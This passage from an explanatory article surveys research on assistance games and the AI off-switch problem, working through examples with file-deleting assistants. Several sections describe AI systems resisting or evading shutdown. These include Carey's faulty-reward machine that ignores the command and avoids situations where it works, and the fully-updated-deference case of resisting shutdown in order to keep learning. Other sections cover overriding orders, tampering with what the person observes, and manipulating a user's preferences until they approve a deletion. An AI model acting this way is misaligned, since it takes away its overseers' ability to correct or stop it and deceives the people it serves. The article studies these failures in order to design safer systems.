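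| switches itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| proposes the action and waits | The person allows it or presses the off switch | E[max(u, 0)], if the person never errs |

A person who never errs allows the action if *u* is positive and stops it if *u* is negative, so waiting for the person's decision yields the larger of *u* and 0. On average, this is at least as good as acting without waiting or switching off. If the machine assigns some probability to *u* being positive and some to it being negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

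Suppose an assistant proposes to delete a batch of exported charts. There is a 90% chance that the person has finished with them, in which case deletion is worth 10. Otherwise the person will have to make the charts again, and deletion is worth −20. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Waiting, so that the person can switch the assistant off if they still need the charts, is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 2 is the value of information from the earlier folder calculations, except that here the person answers by using the off switch or leaving it alone.

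This works only if the machine treats the person's use of the switch as a judgement about *u*. If it treated the person as a random event, like a lightning strike cutting the power, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the value of acting and 0, so it could never exceed the higher of the two. A machine that is certain of *u* gains nothing from the person's judgement, so it is at best indifferent to the switch.

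### People who press it by mistake

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision about the charts with probability *e*, whether or not they need them. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

which is more than 7 only if *e* is below 18%. The limit depends on how confident the machine is and on how much a wrong deletion would cost:

| Chance that deletion is right | Value if it is wrong | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
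|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −20 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99% | −200 | 7.9 | 9.9 − 11.9e | 17% |

A machine that is 99% confident in a decision about replaceable charts would overrule anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. If the possible loss is ten times greater, it should tolerate almost as many mistakes as it did at 90% confidence.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The Boltzmann formula models this by assuming that they allow the action with probability σ(βu). If β is 0.2, they would wrongly stop a good deletion 12% of the time but allow a bad one only 2% of the time, and waiting would be worth 7.9. If β is 0.1, those errors rise to 27% and 12%, and waiting is worth only 6.3, so the machine does better by deleting the charts at once.

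Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance *v*:

gain from waiting = v × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of u) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the machine)

The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person responds to what is at stake. The second is what the machine would lose if people overruled it at random. Their extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so they write that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if the person's rationality is limited, deferring is never the best choice for a machine that has no doubt about what the person wants.

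Developers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what the person wants would wait for permission but often propose the wrong thing. In the simulations, the person got the most value when the machine was exactly as unsure as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience that falls as the machine learns

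*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order from a person in every round. One follows every order. The other treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants and does whatever seems best, even if that differs from the latest order.

The best possible robot always obeys a person who never makes mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, a robot that learns from their orders can serve them better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has switched on manual driving by accident.

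The figures for the charts show that obedience falls over time because the assistant tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes surer. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the learning robot eventually followed only the orders that were best for the person. Less reliable people gained more from this in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

These gains depend on the robot correctly modeling what people might care about. When the simulated robot didn't consider some of the features that mattered to the person, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose an assistant judges files only by age, size and last use. If its owner tells it to keep a small, unopened invoice from 2019, the order will look like a mistake. When the robot considered extra features that didn't matter, it was more obedient than necessary but still learned what the person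 wanted. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that it is missing relevant features. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether its own method, given each order alone, would have picked the same action. With the right features it nearly always should, because a single order usually fits some possible aim. If the method's choice often differs from the order, the robot keeps obeying. The researchers would like robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow an order, but to err towards obedience until then.

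### When each side knows something different

A flawless person may still lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has obtained some code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person knows which version their computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

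| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 (deletes the files) | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 (deletes the files faster) |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the person never makes a mistake.

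In this case, the assistant could say which code it has. The person would then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial remedies are less dependable, since in some of their examples the best assistant defers less often when the person has more information or when the assistant can send a limited message. They also cite research showing that an assistant in such a game can benefit from tampering with what the person sees.

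*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine playing an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive person would want it to. For instance, the machine must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request a shutdown that isn't needed. Yue would have violated the second condition if she had ever stopped her agent by mistake.

### Mistakes that the machine can't see

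People most need an off switch when the machine has been built wrongly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case it is. One machine in ten has a plus sign instead of a minus in its reward function, so it assigns the −50 outcome a value of +54. It takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because it scores both risky outcomes higher than the safe option. The machine is faulty and the case is bad 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from all the other cases.

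Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities the machine starts with) could cause the same failure, even though the machine is uncertain and treats the person's orders as evidence.

If developers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe option and then shut down any machine that disobeys. The average result rises to 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the command works, if it can. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

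- A large reward for shutting down would also lead a machine without the fault to shut down, so it would do nothing useful.
- A reward equal to what the machine expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs it a little, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that developers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the machine is badly wrong. The machine would also need a reason not to remove the module.

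### Fully updated deference

A machine may also resist being stopped because it expects to learn what it needs to know. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes this argument using the example of a machine that considers three possible aims. When its programmers move towards the off switch, the machine rules out the aim it was pursuing, which leaves two that seem equally likely.

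Suppose fully achieving the right aim is worth 100, a compromise between the two possible aims is worth 50, and what people would achieve on their own after a shutdown is worth 60. The machine prefers a shutdown to the compromise. But it could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which aim is right, and then achieve that aim, which is worth 100. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist the shutdown immediately.

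The machine has a reason to defer only because it believes that people's actions reflect the right aim. If developers designed it to believe that it can't learn the right aim by watching people, it would have no reason to treat a person pressing the off switch as informative.

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledged a version of the problem in 2016. In its model, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about *u*. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

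This would benefit people if the right aim is one of the two the machine is considering, because they would get 100 instead of 60. But the machine may confidently pursue something they hate if the right aim was never on its list. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

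Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible aim only if its designers had given every better aim a probability of zero. If they had excluded people's exact aim but included one close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible value, people would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action, and people may object to it if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the machine should propose it and wait, as with any other action.

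Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning long before it is certain, once further evidence no longer seems worth collecting, and that it can predict when this will happen. He argued that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the machine far from what they value by that point. A machine with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

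The blog post identifies the main disagreement as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. This seems avoidable in the project folder case, because there are few plausible aims and the person can inspect the result. Yudkowsky's worry is harder to dismiss for a machine that has to learn everything people value, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction while it is still learning, but developers would need another safeguard, such as Carey's module, in case it learns the wrong thing.

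### Building machines that can play

The same exchange covered whether deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, could produce such a machine. Russell cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a trained neural network with an older technique that searches through possible moves.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) adapted that program to an assistance game. A player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

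A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its network predicts the player's next actions and the reward for its own, and the search uses these predictions to choose a move. The table shows results with a simulated player and houses that weren't used in training:

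| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study, human players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

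This shows that deep learning can produce an assistant that acts on an uncertain belief about a complicated goal. It doesn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, who had already accepted that programs can learn clearly defined goals in artificial worlds. The researchers knew exactly what counted as a correct block, but nobody can score how tidy a folder is so precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the approach to language models and coding assistants.

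Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide guarantees for games that repeat many times. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts, and the assistant responds to that action. The person and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward from the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game continues. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the two agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

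No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in every game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, though many games may be easier than the worst case. The larger obstacle to practical use is that the person also has to follow a learning algorithm and give the assistant the exact reward after every round, which a real user would not do.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that in some games, one action can completely reveal a person's goal. In one such game, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants A must place their block at the side, but a person who wants B can start with either position, so placing it on top reveals that they want B.

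Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20% and assumes that people act as if they were alone. If the person places a block at the side, the probability of A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. The robot also completes B if the person starts on top, so someone who wants A can't get it whatever they do.

A robot that expects people to choose informative actions instead concludes that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have started on top to leave no doubt. Starting on top is also as good a way to build B as any, so the person loses nothing by being informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and sending that signal doesn't set the person back. Their proof assumes that the person almost never departs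 from the best action, and they tested the reasoning on this example without human players.

Milli and Dragan's warning about people who aren't trying to teach applies here too. If people who want B start at the side half the time, the robot that expects signals will build the wrong shape in 40% of games (0.8 × 0.5), and the other robot in 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that the robot that expects signals gives people more control. Someone who gets the wrong shape from it can start on top next time, but nothing a person does will make the other robot build A.

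### People without one fixed reward

In these games, θ exists before play begins and playing doesn't alter it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed in advance. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences react to earlier rounds.

People's preferences do change in response to AI systems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what people want. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for such changes and find that each either permits influence that people might not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

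An off switch offers little protection against an assistant that changes what the person wants. Suppose permanent deletion of the old files is worth −100 to the person with the project folder. An assistant praises tidy disks every day for a month, until the person values deletion at 10. It then asks permission, and they agree. The person makes no mistake by their current standards, and the assistant scores 10 for something they would have refused a month earlier. The formula E[max(*u*, 0)] counts this as a success because it uses the value of *u* at the time of the decision.

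People may also have only fragments of a preference. Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) starts from the simplified mental pictures people use to compare a few outcomes while ignoring everything else. Someone may picture the folder with and without its old drafts and prefer it without, never having considered that a tax inspector might ask to see them. Armstrong proposes combining such fragments into a single utility function, using people's views about their own preferences to help settle conflicts. Under that proposal, a developer constructs θ, and different methods could give different results.

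*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but drops the assumption that one precise utility function describes the person. People sometimes can't rank two options, and the paper argues that a machine should represent this instead of treating it as uncertainty about a hidden utility value. For example, if someone can't say whether they prefer a complete archive or an easily searchable folder, observing them longer may not reveal a preference.

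Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a rational person doesn't have to act as if maximizing a single utility function. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards. An office assistant that followed them would keep the company's signed contract even if the employee whose folder it was in would be happy to lose it.

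Defenders of assistance games can answer some of this. In the off-switch calculation, the person only has to judge whether one proposed action is better than doing nothing, so a complete utility function isn't needed. Someone with no settled view about archives can still say "don't delete that". Laidlaw and colleagues also allow θ to be any information that defines the shared goal, such as the tests a program must pass, rather than only a person's tastes. In principle, then, it could include an office's rules about contracts or a person's wish not to be talked into things.

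But the designers would have to include those possibilities in the machine's initial beliefs, or it would never learn them. The basic game also has only one person in it. If the employee allows the deletion but the company's lawyer would have stopped it, someone has to decide who should control the switch, and the machine can't learn that just by watching the employee.
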